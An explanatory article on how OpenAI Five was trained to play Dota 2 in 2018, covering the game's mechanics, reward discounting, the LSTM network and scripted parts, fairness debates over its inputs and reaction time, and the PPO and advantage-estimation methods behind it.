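# OpenAI Five in 2018: how the Dota 2 agents were trained and what their match results showed

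## Dota 2, reinforcement learning and OpenAI's project

In June 2018 the research company OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, had begun to beat amateur human teams at the video game Dota 2. On 5 August the networks won two of three games against a team of commentators and former professionals (OpenAI, 2018). On 22 and 23 August they lost both their games against top players at The International, the game's annual world championship.

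A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the process of adjusting them. OpenAI scripted a few tasks, such as buying items, and the networks learned the rest by playing against copies of themselves. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2018) concluded that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, can produce long-term planning at an achievable scale and without fundamental advances. The team had expected otherwise when it started. This conclusion goes well beyond the match results, because machines might beat people at Dota 2 through inhuman precision in fights, without any planning. Telling planning from precision takes some knowledge of the game, of what the training rewards, and of what would count as strategy.

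### How a game works

Two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one character, a hero, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a large building inside the enemy base. Three paths called lanes (top, middle and bottom) join the bases. Every 30 seconds, small groups of computer-controlled soldiers, the creeps, leave each base along the lanes and attack any enemies they meet. Defensive towers guard the lanes, so the towers still standing roughly show which team controls the map. Each team's safe lane is the outer lane it can hold more easily, and that lane is the other team's hard lane.

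Heroes grow stronger through experience and gold. They gain experience when enemies die nearby, which raises their level and unlocks abilities, and they spend gold on items. The gold for a creep goes to whoever lands the killing blow, called the last hit (Kotaku, 2017), so a player who is farming (steadily collecting creep gold) has to time each blow. A hero who dies loses some gold and spends a while off the map. Professional teams give most of the gold to core heroes, because these start out fragile and become decisive once they own expensive items. Support heroes need little gold and contribute healing, stuns and slowing spells. Players number the five roles from 1 to 5 by how much gold each one needs.

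A team sees only the areas around its own units and buildings, and fog hides everything else. Players can plant wards, small items that reveal the ground around them. The fog also hides Roshan, the strongest neutral monster. The team that kills it gets an item that brings one hero back to life. Couriers carry purchases from the base to the heroes. In 2018, each team normally had a single courier, which the enemy could kill, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). A later update, described by Kotaku, gave every player a courier.

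Before the match begins, the teams take turns picking heroes, and banning others, from a pool of more than 100. This draft commits a team to a kind of plan. Some line-ups have to push early, marching down a lane together to take towers, while others need to farm for a long time before they can fight at all.

### Why the game is hard to learn

An average game runs for 45 minutes at 30 frames a second, or about 80,000 frames. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, which comes to roughly 20,000 decisions. OpenAI set this against chess, which usually ends before 40 moves, and Go, which usually ends before 150. (The chess figure is 80 in Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the project's main technical paper, which also covers the 2019 victory over the world champions OG. Presumably they count both players' moves.)

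The comparison slightly overstates Dota 2's strategic complexity, because nearly every chess move matters strategically, while most Dota decisions are just another step or another attack on the same creep. This also makes the game difficult for a learning system, since the few decisions that settle a game are scattered among thousands that hardly matter, and the final result doesn't show which ones mattered.

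The fog also makes Dota 2 difficult, because players must infer what their opponents are doing from partial information, whereas chess and Go hide nothing. By OpenAI's 2018 count, a player has an average of about 1,000 valid actions at each point, compared with 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Valve, which makes the game, also updated it about once every two weeks.

### Reward, value and the price of a tower

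Reinforcement learning treats the player as an agent that repeatedly observes, acts and receives a numerical reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which Berner and colleagues define as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

OpenAI noted that controlling the map in Dota 2 often means giving up gold, because grouping up to attack towers takes time away from farming. For example, a hero may be farming in the bottom lane while four team-mates gather to attack the middle tower. The hero can stay and earn reward for gold within seconds, or walk over to help and earn nothing until the tower falls.

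Which choice is better depends on how much a delayed reward counts. In the standard formulation, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, set out, the agent maximises the expected value of the return

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. Each timestep of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the gold is worth 1 point now and the tower 3 points in three minutes' time. OpenAI began the training run behind its June announcement with γ at 0.998, which halves a reward's weight every 46 seconds. Three minutes is almost four halvings, so the tower counts for about 0.2 and the hero should stay and farm. OpenAI then raised γ in stages to 0.9997, a half-life of about five minutes. Now the tower counts for about 2 and the hero should go.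 A change of less than 0.002 in one setting has reversed the decision.

OpenAI later raised the discount factor, γ, further. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a γ of 1 − 1/6300, which works out to a half-life of nearly ten minutes, and says the aim was to give more weight to towers and victory and less to farming and kills.

A high γ only fixes what the agent should maximise, though. It gives no clue as to which of the roughly 1,350 decisions that a hero makes in those three minutes helped to bring the tower down. Researchers call this the problem of credit assignment, and the usual aid is a value function: an estimate, for any situation s, of the return that the agent can expect from there under its current policy. For a correct value function,

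$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

where s′ is the situation one timestep later. Say the estimate stands at 1.5 while the five heroes are spread out, and at 1.9 once they have gathered in front of the tower. The moves that gathered them then look better than expected, and training can make them more likely, even though the tower is still standing. So the agent doesn't have to wait three minutes for its signal. It does need accurate estimates, and an untrained network's estimates are worthless. Whether they could become good enough across thousands of timesteps was, in 2017, very much in doubt.

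In self-play, the agent plays against a current or older copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) contrasts this with learning from a fixed set of human examples, which limit how well the agent can play. The weakness of self-play is that the agent practises only against what its copies try.

### From one hero to five

OpenAI first tried the method on a much smaller version of the game, with one hero on each side. In early June 2017 its bot beat a tester whose matchmaking rating was 1,500, a level that 85% of players reach. On 8 July it narrowly beat a semi-professional for the first time, a player rated 7,500, higher than 99.99% of players. A month later it was beating the best players in the world. It won 10–0 against Arteezy and 6–0 against SumaiL, the top one-against-one player, and on 11 August it beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0 on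 the main stage of The International. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot learned from scratch by self-play, without imitating human games or searching through future moves, and names a team of five as the next step.

The one-against-one bot had weaknesses that players could exploit. A professional called Pajkatt won a game against it by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. OpenAI responded by adding that purchase to the ones the bot encountered in training. Players at a public event then played more than 1,000 games looking for other ways to beat it. One successful trick was to lure wave after wave of the bot's creeps into chasing a hero around the map, until there were dozens of them and the bot's undefended tower wore down. OpenAI thought it could fix such weaknesses one at a time in the one-against-one game. With five heroes a side, it wrote, strange situations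 like these are part of the game, and the system would have to handle ones it had never seen.

The company's first idea for the full game was to start from human play. It had collected 5.8 million expert-level games and called behavioural cloning (training a network to copy what people did) a well-established starting point. The system it announced ten months later used no human games.

Few people in the field would have expected that. The researcher Irpan argued in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that reinforcement learning tended to lack long-term strategy and that the full game needed new ideas. On this view, one-against-one play is mostly "micro", the precise handling of a single character, where a program that reads exact positions and health has an obvious edge. The larger decisions about the map would be the hard part.

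Earlier results supported this pessimism. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) tested standard agents on *StarCraft II*, another long game with a hidden map, in which a player commands a whole army. The agents reached about a novice's level on small practice tasks but made no significant progress on the full game. Published work also used short time horizons. According to OpenAI, the longest half-life for future rewards in the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm later used to train OpenAI Five, was half a second. With that half-life, an agent would give almost no weight to the reward for destroying a tower three minutes later.

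Many researchers thought the remedy was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which the agent chooses among "options" as well as single actions. Klissarov and colleagues define an option by three components: a policy to follow, a rule for when it may start, and a rule for when it ends. A high-level policy might select "take the middle tower", and a low-level one would handle the walking and hitting until the tower fell or the attack failed. If an option lasted 30 seconds on average, a 45-minute game would contain 90 high-level decisions, about as many as a chess game. Credit assignment gets easier to the same degree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a "flat" agent has to evaluate every primitive action, while a hierarchical one can separate the credit for choosing a goal from the credit for carrying it out. The approach was still current when OpenAI Five went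 to Vancouver for The International. The following month, *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) used several levels of abstraction to make StarCraft tractable.

None of this proved that flat agents would fail. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, a policy over single actions can always represent the best possible play, whereas a fixed set of options may exclude it. Discovering a good hierarchy can also take more data and computation than solving the problem directly. The doubts about flat agents were therefore about how much data and computation they would need to learn. OpenAI replied in June 2018 that existing algorithms deserved more credit, at least when run at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring. Its own agents trained on 180 years of play per day. Whether OpenAI was right depends on whether these agents had learned to plan over minutes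 or had only become very good at playing the next few seconds.

### Three senses of strategic learning

*A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, sorts decisions by how long a player keeps to them. Reactive control of a single unit lasts about a second, tactics for a group of units about 30 seconds, and strategy for everything the player owns about three minutes. The survey also lists collaboration between programs and opponent modelling among the field's early challenges. This suggests three abilities that can be assessed separately in Dota 2.

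Planning ahead means acting now for a payoff that comes minutes later. Evidence of it would be an agent giving up immediate gold or safety for a later gain that depends on that sacrifice. The sacrifice should also depend on the training horizon. If agents trained with a reward half-life of seconds play just as well, they aren't planning over minutes.

Coordination means five heroes carry out one plan across the map. A good group fight is weak evidence of it, because five heroes who each attack the nearest enemy will look coordinated when they stand together. Better evidence comes from heroes who are far apart but whose actions make sense only as parts of one plan, as when a team abandons one lane because it is about to win another.

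Adaptation means changing course during the game in response to the opponent's plan. The magic wand episode doesn't count, because OpenAI's engineers spotted the problem and changed the training. A network with fixed parameters can still adapt in this sense, because its policy takes in the history of observations and can act differently once the opponents have shown their plan. Adapting is hard when that plan never came up in self-play. An agent that plans ahead and coordinates well could still fail to adapt by running the same good plan against everybody, and a team that found the flaw in that plan could then beat it repeatedly.

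## What the agents observed and how they chose actions

OpenAI Five received the state of the game as a long list of numbers. A neural network made most of its decisions, and fixed rules written by OpenAI's engineers made the rest.

This section follows one hero through a single timestep, the 0.133 seconds between one decision and the next. The hero is killing creeps in the bottom lane while four team-mates gather at the middle tower. The fullest account of the system, by Berner and colleagues, describes it as it was in April 2019. The 2018 versions differed in several ways that affect how to interpret the 2018 results.

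### The game as a list of numbers

OpenAI Five read the state of the game through Valve's programming interface for bot writers, not from images of the screen. In June 2018 OpenAI said each observation contained 20,000 numbers. The final system received about 16,000, made up of 14,534 continuous or yes-or-no values and 1,200 categorical values, such as a unit's type or an item's name. OpenAI dropped some obsolete entries in autumn 2018, which may explain part of the difference.

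Most of the numbers describe units. The final list has slots for 189 units: five heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards and a courier for each team, plus 15 neutral monsters. Each slot holds the unit's position, the direction it faces, its speed, its attack damage and its health over the last 16 timesteps. Hero slots also hold the hero's level, items and mana (the energy that abilities use up), and the cooldown of each ability (the wait before it can be used again). The agent playing the hero in the bottom lane therefore receives the exact health of the creep in front of it and, at the same time, the exact positions of its four teammates on the other side of the map.

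The software leaves units hidden by fog out of the agent's observation. But when an enemy hero walks into the fog, the agent keeps receiving that hero's last visible state and the time since it was last seen. Some of what might look like memory is therefore already in the observation. OpenAI improved these entries in November 2018, so the agents that played that summer presumably received a cruder version.

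The numerical observations also left out some things that human players could see on the screen. Until shortly before the June announcement, they didn't include shrapnel, an ability that rains projectiles on a patch of ground. The agents learned to leave the affected area because their health was falling, but they didn't learn to avoid entering it.

### From numbers to memory

The number of visible units changes constantly, but this kind of network needs an input of fixed length. In the network diagram that OpenAI (2018) released for the June version, a small network turns the numbers for each unit into a vector, a list of fixed length. Max-pooling then combines the vectors by keeping the largest value in each position. For example, the vectors (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1) for two creeps combine into (0.7, 0.9), and adding a third creep wouldn't make the result longer. The network does this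 separately for allied heroes, enemy heroes, each side's other units, and neutral monsters, and then joins the results into one vector.

That vector goes into the LSTM (long short-term memory), a layer that carries a memory from one timestep to the next. In the standard design the memory $c$ is a list of numbers, one for each unit of the layer, which changes at every timestep according to

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

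where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The new content, $g_t$, depends on the current observation and on the layer's previous output. The entries of $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new content to write. An entry can last for thousands of timesteps if $f$ stays very close to 1 and $i$ close to 0. An agent would need something like this to act on what the opponents did five minutes ago, and it is where OpenAI later looked for signs of plans.

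OpenAI enlarged this layer twice in 2018:

| Version | LSTM units | Parameters | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | 1,024 | about 14.5 million | OpenAI staff, audience and amateur teams |
| 30 June 2018 (main run begins) | 2,048 | 43.4 million | the Benchmark, 5 August |
| 18 August 2018 | 2,048 | 43.8 million | The International, 22–23 August |
| 26 August 2018 | 4,096 | 156.7 million | private matches from October |
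| April 2019 | 4,096 | 158.5 million | OG, 13 April 2019 |

The June parameter count of 14.5 million is an estimate, based on OpenAI's figure of 58 megabytes and the usual four bytes per parameter. The starting date of the main run is also slightly uncertain. Berner and colleagues date it from 30 June, but in August OpenAI traced some of the Benchmark network's parameters back to 9 June. The run probably inherited them through surgery, OpenAI's method of carrying a trained network over to a changed design.

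Doubling the width of an LSTM roughly quadruples its parameters, because every unit takes input from every other. OpenAI enlarged the LSTM for the second time three days after its last game at The International. The network that lost there had little more than a quarter of the parameters of the network that later beat the world champions, so some of the improvement may have come from size alone.

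### Choosing an action

The output of the LSTM feeds several "heads", small layers that each choose one part of the action. Before they run, hand-written filters remove whatever is impossible at that moment, such as an ability on cooldown or an attack with no valid target nearby. In the two games against OG, an average of 8.1 primary actions survived the filters. The network compares a vector $h$, which it computes from the LSTM's output, with a learned vector $e_a$ for each remaining action $a$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

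$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot e_a)}{\sum_b \exp(h \cdot e_b)}$$

Suppose the hero in the bottom lane has three options, and the scores are 2 for attacking the creep, 1 for walking and 0 for teleporting. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The agent picks an option at random using these probabilities, which training changes by shifting the scores.

Some actions also need a target or destination, such as attacks and teleports. Other heads select one of the 189 units, a point on a nine-by-nine grid around the hero or its target, and a delay of zero to three frames. Multiplying all the possibilities gives 1,837,080 combinations, most of them invalid. Berner and colleagues counted between 8,000 and 80,000 valid ones at an average timestep, depending on the hero. OpenAI's 2018 figure of about 1,000 is much lower, apparently mainly because it left out the continuous parts of an action,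 such as the exact position.

In June the heads that chose the parts of an action worked independently, so one could pick a healing spell while another picked an enemy as the target. An action with an invalid target does nothing. OpenAI's (2018) diagram of the August version adds the selected action as an input, presumably so that the choice of target could depend on it.

The heads for teleporting and placing wards matter more for strategy than the rest. Heroes rarely teleport across the map, and Berner and colleagues explain that the learning signal for teleport destinations would be lost among the thousands of ordinary target choices. They therefore gave teleporting its own head, which both 2018 diagrams already include. When OpenAI first trained the agents to place wards, one head chose both where to walk and where to put a ward, and the agents often dropped wards in whatever direction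 they seemed to be walking. OpenAI then split that head into two copies, one for walking and one for wards, so that they could learn different things.

The engineers gave the agents modest help by designing the network to treat repositioning across the map as a different kind of decision from picking a target in a fight. They didn't tell the hero in the bottom lane when to teleport to the middle tower.

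### Five copies of one network

Berner and colleagues describe five replicas of the network with identical parameters, one for each hero. Each replica keeps its own memory, which may be what OpenAI meant in June when it wrote that the system used "a separate LSTM for each hero". The size of the June network supports this reading. An LSTM has four sets of weights, so the connections among 1,024 units take 4 × 1,024 × 1,024 parameters, or about 4.2 million. Five independently trained LSTMs would need about 21 million for these connections alone, but the whole network had only about 14.5 million.

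The five replicas in the final system receive almost the same observations, because a Dota 2 team shares its vision. The only inputs that differ are a description of the hero each replica controls, the terrain around that hero, the hero's previous action and a few relative measures such as the distance to each unit. This makes some kinds of coordination much easier than they are for people. For example, a human team has to discuss which tower to attack, but two replicas controlling heroes at opposite ends of the map will tend to make the same choice because they run the same function on almost the same numbers.

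OpenAI stressed in its June post that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. Irpan (2018) had expected them to need one, even if it only reported what each team-mate had just done, and at first found it striking that a single setting for shared reward was enough. Irpan was less surprised on reflection, because every agent receives the full state of its team-mates. If a hero's mana drops and one of its abilities goes on cooldown, the others can infer that it has just cast a spell.

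The statement about communication was no longer fully accurate by August. The August diagram includes a step, absent from June's, that takes the first 512 of 2,048 values from each of the five replicas and max-pools them across the team. Berner and colleagues describe the same operation in the final network, on the first quarter of the vector. It is meant to let each replica respond to the few inputs that only another replica receives. Because the pooling comes before the LSTM, it shares limited information about observations and nothing from any hero's memory. It probably added little, since nearly all the inputs are identical, although Berner and colleagues didn't test the network without those separate inputs.

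When the heroes converge on one tower at the right moment, they are coordinated in the sense that their actions fit together, but that doesn't mean five separate agents had learned to negotiate a plan, because the design removed most of the need to negotiate.

### What the scripts decided

In 2018, scripts rather than the network made several decisions that human players treat as part of strategy. The scripts bought items, chose the order in which each hero improved its abilities, controlled the courier, and handled buyback, a payment that returns a dead hero to the game at once. OpenAI gave the network control of buyback in December 2018. In the final system, another rule kept roughly the most valuable items in the active slots.

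Each hero bought its items from a prepared list. The agents decided when to use an item and could fight differently depending on what they carried, but they couldn't change the list in response to their opponents. Purchases are one of the main ways human players adapt, but no OpenAI Five agent could surprise its opponents during a game with an unexpected purchase like Pajkatt's early magic wand.

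Through the lists, people also did some of the agents' long-term planning in advance. Saving for an expensive item means accepting weakness now in return for strength much later, and people had already made that choice. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, who writes Dota 2 guides as Tortedelini, for guides and item builds. During training they varied the lists at random, partly by inserting items in proportion to how often people buy them for that hero. They call this the only part of the system that relied on data from human games, which makes it a small exception to OpenAI's statement that it used none.

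After the defeats at The International, OpenAI named removing "the last pieces of scripted logic" among the things it thought the system needed. But an agent given control of a new action might quickly learn never to use it, and then never discover the few situations in which it helps. When OpenAI first gave the network control of buyback all at once, the network used it worse than the script had, and the agents began adapting their whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it. Introducing the action gradually avoided this. The scripts for items, abilities and the courier remained when the agents beat OG, and Berner and colleagues saw no reason to remove them after that.

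The agents could still learn a large part of the game: where to go, when to fight, whom to attack, when to farm, which towers to take and where to place wards. Any evidence that they learned strategy in 2018 has to come from those choices, because a script decided when to buy items and use buyback.

### The fairness objection

Many players thought the contest was unfair because the agents had exact, instant knowledge of everything their team could see. Matthew Gault made this case in August 2018 for Motherboard, Vice's technology site. In an excerpt on Slashdot, *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*, he wrote that the bots won thanks to "significant guardrails and an inhuman advantage". Tournament organisers have disqualified people for using a mouse with programmed shortcuts, and Gault compared OpenAI Five to a whole team with "programmable mice and telepathy".

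*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) sorts complaints of this kind into seven dimensions of fairness, including experience, computing power and common sense. The two that matter most for video games are input fairness (whether both sides receive the same information in the same form) and output fairness (whether they act through the same controls at the same speed). OpenAI Five had an advantage on both. It received the units' health and attack values all together and named its target directly, while a person has to click on units one at a time to read those values and make imprecise mouse movements to cast a spell. The Register (2018) noted that both teams had access to the same facts but not at the same time, since people must move their view around the map.

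OpenAI conceded the difference but accepted it because the project was meant to study planning and high-level decisions, and image recognition would have been a distraction. Rendering every training game as pixels would also have needed thousands of extra graphics processors. The agents acted at a rate within human range, averaging 150 to 170 actions a minute with a ceiling of 450. Irpan thought the agents could observe the game far better than any human, but he didn't object to that either.

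Canaan and colleagues partly agree. They argue that if researchers insisted on pixel input, nobody could make progress on game-playing until someone had essentially solved computer vision. Pixel input also wouldn't put programs and people on equal terms, because a program can still judge whether an enemy is within range of a spell far more accurately than a person can.

This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't quite answer the objection to the match results. Judging whether the agents had learned strategy requires knowing how much of each win came from better fighting. Canaan and colleagues cite the researcher Mike Cook, who viewed the project positively overall but warned that skill in a few parts of the game, such as team fights, could make the agents seem more widely competent than they were. A team that wins nearly every even fight can win the game simply by grouping up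 and marching down a lane.

The agents received exact numbers but had to learn how to use them, and they learned some uses much better than others. Last-hitting, for example, depends on comparing a creep's health with one's own attack damage. The June agents received both figures, but OpenAI reported that they were weak at last-hitting, at about the level of a median player by one professional commentator's estimate.

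### Reaction time

The June agents reacted to events in 80 milliseconds on average, which OpenAI acknowledged was faster than people can react. In July OpenAI increased the reaction time to 200 milliseconds. It reported no evidence that this changed the agents' play, and explained that their strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes.

OpenAI probably made the July change by adding a timestep between each observation and the action that responds to it. If the agent observes every fourth frame, an unexpected event reaches the network one to four frames after it happens, or 83 milliseconds on average. In the system that Berner and colleagues describe, the game then runs for another four frames while the network computes, so each action responds to the previous observation. This brings the total delay to five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. The extra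 timestep also saved computation because the game and the network no longer had to wait for each other. Berner and colleagues compare the delay with about 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests, and add that people probably react more slowly in a real game.

If OpenAI is right that the delay didn't change play, reflexes can't have been the main source of the agents' strength. But OpenAI based this on an informal impression and gave no figures. In self-play the delay slows both sides equally, so the games could look much the same even if quick reactions had helped a lot against people. Matches between the fast and slow versions, or each version against the same human team, would have been more informative.

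A reaction delay doesn't remove the agents' other advantages. The five replicas receive an event in the same timestep and can respond to it together, each knowing the exact distances involved. This may be why Cook still saw the agents interrupt spells and combine powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, even at 200 milliseconds. By the OG match in April 2019, Irpan (2019) thought the agents looked like a player with very good mechanics, and guessed that OpenAI had put a fixed delay between deciding on an action and carrying it out. That guess fits the design well, but if the delay had been in place since the previous July, it doesn't explain why the agents' play now seemed more human.

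### The "cheating" observations

OpenAI maintained throughout that the agents had access only to information that a human player could obtain. Valve's bot interface supports this, since a program can't use it to query areas under fog. But according to Berner and colleagues' list of changes to the main training run, OpenAI switched to the single-courier rule and removed observations labelled "cheating" on 18 August 2018, four days before the first game at The International.

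Berner and colleagues don't say what these were. Their discussion of the fog refers readers to an appendix of mishaps for a qualification about cheating, but the appendix doesn't discuss it. The quotation marks may mean that the advantage was trivial, such as a timer that a person could work out with some effort, or it may have been something more useful, such as signs of enemies in the fog. Without knowing which, readers can't tell how much it helped.

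The date these inputs were removed affects how much we can conclude from each match. The network that won the Benchmark on 5 August probably still had them, and the June versions may have had them too. The agents lost their two games at The International after the removal, so on this point the defeats are clearer evidence than the victories. However, the agents had trained for only a few days under the new conditions, which could have made them play somewhat worse.

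## Training by self-play with PPO

OpenAI reported in June 2018 that the heroes of OpenAI Five walked aimlessly around the map in their first games. After several hours of training, they farmed in lanes and fought over the middle of the map, and after several days they moved between lanes to gain an advantage. They became good at attacking towers as a group of five only with further training. OpenAI trained the agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm its researchers had published the year before. The team had also considered Q-learning, evolutionary strategies and other methods, but according to Berner and colleagues, PPO was the first to show progress.

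In June 2018, the writer gwern called the method "incredibly simple" on Reddit because it had no search, learned model of the game or hierarchy, and attributed its success to brute force with a simulator. That's roughly right, but a few parts of the method strongly affected what the agents could learn.

### The clipped objective

PPO is a policy gradient method. Such methods use games played with the current policy to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. They then adjust the network's parameters to make the better actions more likely. The estimates hold only for policies close to the one used in those games, so a large adjustment based on one batch can ruin the policy.

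Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit the adjustment by having training maximise

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here θ is the network's parameters and θ_old is their values before the update. At timestep t the agent was in situation s_t and took action a_t, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gives that action. The ratio r_t starts at 1 and rises as the action becomes more likely. Â_t is the estimated advantage, and Ê_t is an average over a batch of timesteps. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. OpenAI Five used an ε of 0.2.

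Suppose the hero in the bottom lane had a 10% chance of teleporting to the middle tower and did so, with an advantage of +2. If training raises the probability to 11%, the ratio is 1.1 and both terms equal 2.2. At 12%, both equal 2.4. At 15%, the unclipped term would be 3, but the clipped term stays at 2.4, and PPO uses the smaller term. Raising the probability above 12% doesn't increase the objective for this timestep, so the timestep no longer contributes a gradient that raises it.

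If the advantage were −2 instead, and other timesteps in the batch had still pushed the probability up to 15%, the unclipped and clipped terms would be −3 and −2.4. The objective takes the minimum, −3, which is the unclipped term, so it still pushes the probability back down at full strength. Clipping therefore removes only the incentive to move the probability too far in the direction the advantage favors.

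Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method without clipping averaged −0.39 because it ended up far worse than random on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned quickly and stably, with the best average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, but by the end of training an older algorithm, ACER, was best in 28 games and PPO in 19. The networks in the robotics comparison had only two layers of 64 units, so the results were weak evidence of how PPO would do on a game like Dota 2.

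### Estimating the advantage

The advantage estimate relies on the value function v, which predicts the return from each situation. In OpenAI Five the same LSTM feeds both the action heads and the value estimate. After each timestep, training can compare what the network predicted with what it got:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

If δ is positive, the reward plus the new estimate came out higher than the old estimate. A single δ is a poor guide, because an action's effects may take a few timesteps to show. OpenAI used generalized advantage estimation, a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, which adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

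$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With λ at 0.95, a surprise ten timesteps (1.3 seconds) after an action gets about 60% of the full weight, and one 100 timesteps (13 seconds) after it gets less than 1%. The weights add up to the equivalent of about 20 timesteps, or 2.7 seconds, at full weight.

Choosing λ involves a trade-off. At λ = 1 the estimate counts everything until the end of the game, so the estimated advantage of one teleport would include the effects of luck and of nine other heroes' decisions over the next half-hour. At λ = 0 it depends entirely on the next value estimate, which may be wrong. In the 2015 experiments, where simulated robots learned to walk and stand up, values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. Those episodes lasted at most 2,000 timesteps, about a tenth of a Dota 2 game.

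The full PPO objective has two more terms:

$$L = L^{CLIP} - c_1\left(v(s_t) - v_t^{targ}\right)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)$$

The first trains the value function by penalising the squared gap between its estimate and a target computed from later rewards and value estimates. The second is the entropy bonus, where S = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s) measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. For the three options in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is about 0.83. If the policy were almost certain, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be about 0.11.

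OpenAI initially set c₂ to 0.01, which makes the bonus about 0.007 larger for the more open policy. This difference is small, but it applies at every timestep and discourages the policy from becoming more certain when the advantages don't support it. An agent that stopped teleporting would never discover when teleporting helps. In short test runs, Berner and colleagues found that 0.01 worked best and that removing the bonus slowed learning but did not prevent it. OpenAI lowered the coefficient to 0.001 during the main run.

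### Half-life and horizon

OpenAI's publications measure the discount factor in two ways that are easy to confuse. The June announcement gives a half-life, while Berner and colleagues give a horizon, H. With a timestep T of 0.133 seconds,

$$\text{half-life} = T\,\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \gamma}, \qquad H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

For a γ of 0.998, the half-life is 346 timesteps, or 46 seconds, and the horizon is 0.133 / 0.002, or 67 seconds. A reward 67 seconds away still counts for about 37% of its full value, so the horizon isn't a cut-off. The half-life is always about 0.69 times the horizon, so a "five-minute" half-life and a "seven-minute" horizon can describe the same agent.

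| γ | Half-life | Horizon | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds | start of the run behind the June announcement |
| 0.9997 | 5.1 minutes | 7.4 minutes | end of that run |
| 1 − 1/6300 | 9.7 minutes | 14 minutes | end of the main run, 2019 |

The main run also began with a short horizon of about 60 seconds. Starting short makes sense because a longer horizon includes more of the future in every estimate, which adds noise. Berner and colleagues also expected only agents that were already skilled to learn long-range planning. An agent that can't yet win a fight gains little from a plan that depends on winning one five minutes later.

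### Learning over minutes from two-second samples

Training an LSTM requires calculating how a small change to each parameter would have changed the network's outputs. The memory at each timestep depends on the memory before it, so in principle this calculation runs back to the start of the game. Over 20,000 timesteps, that would take an enormous amount of computation. OpenAI cut the games into samples of 16 timesteps and ran the calculation back only within each sample. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* gives the length of a sample as 2.1 seconds of game time, in games that could last an hour. One commenter in gwern's Reddit thread found it impressive that the agents still did things that helped them only several minutes later.

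They could do so because the value function passes credit for a reward back to earlier situations. When the middle tower falls, the heroes receive a reward, and training raises the value estimate for the situations just before it. The next time heroes reach one of those situations, the raised estimate becomes part of the target for the situations before that, and so on back through the game.

Each step back can be fairly long. The game machines sent their data in segments of 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds of play. Berner and colleagues trained a separate output to predict the winner. When a segment ended before the game did, they used the network's own prediction at the end of the segment as the target for the whole segment. They say they trained value functions similarly. If so, a reward three minutes away could affect the current value estimate in five or six steps.

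After enough games, the value estimate rises as soon as the heroes begin to gather, so a hero who leaves the bottom lane to join them gets a positive advantage within the two or three seconds set by λ. Schulman and colleagues explained in a 2015 paper that a perfect value function turns the delayed effect of an action into an immediate one. An imperfect value function does this only partly, and its errors affect the policy.

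This may be why methods with a value function have lasted. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still counts PPO among the most used reinforcement-learning algorithms. In language-model training, PPO competes with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which saves computation by dropping the value function and comparing several attempts at the same task. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares the two over more than 1,200 training runs and reports that GRPO needs larger batches to match PPO on longer or more complex tasks.

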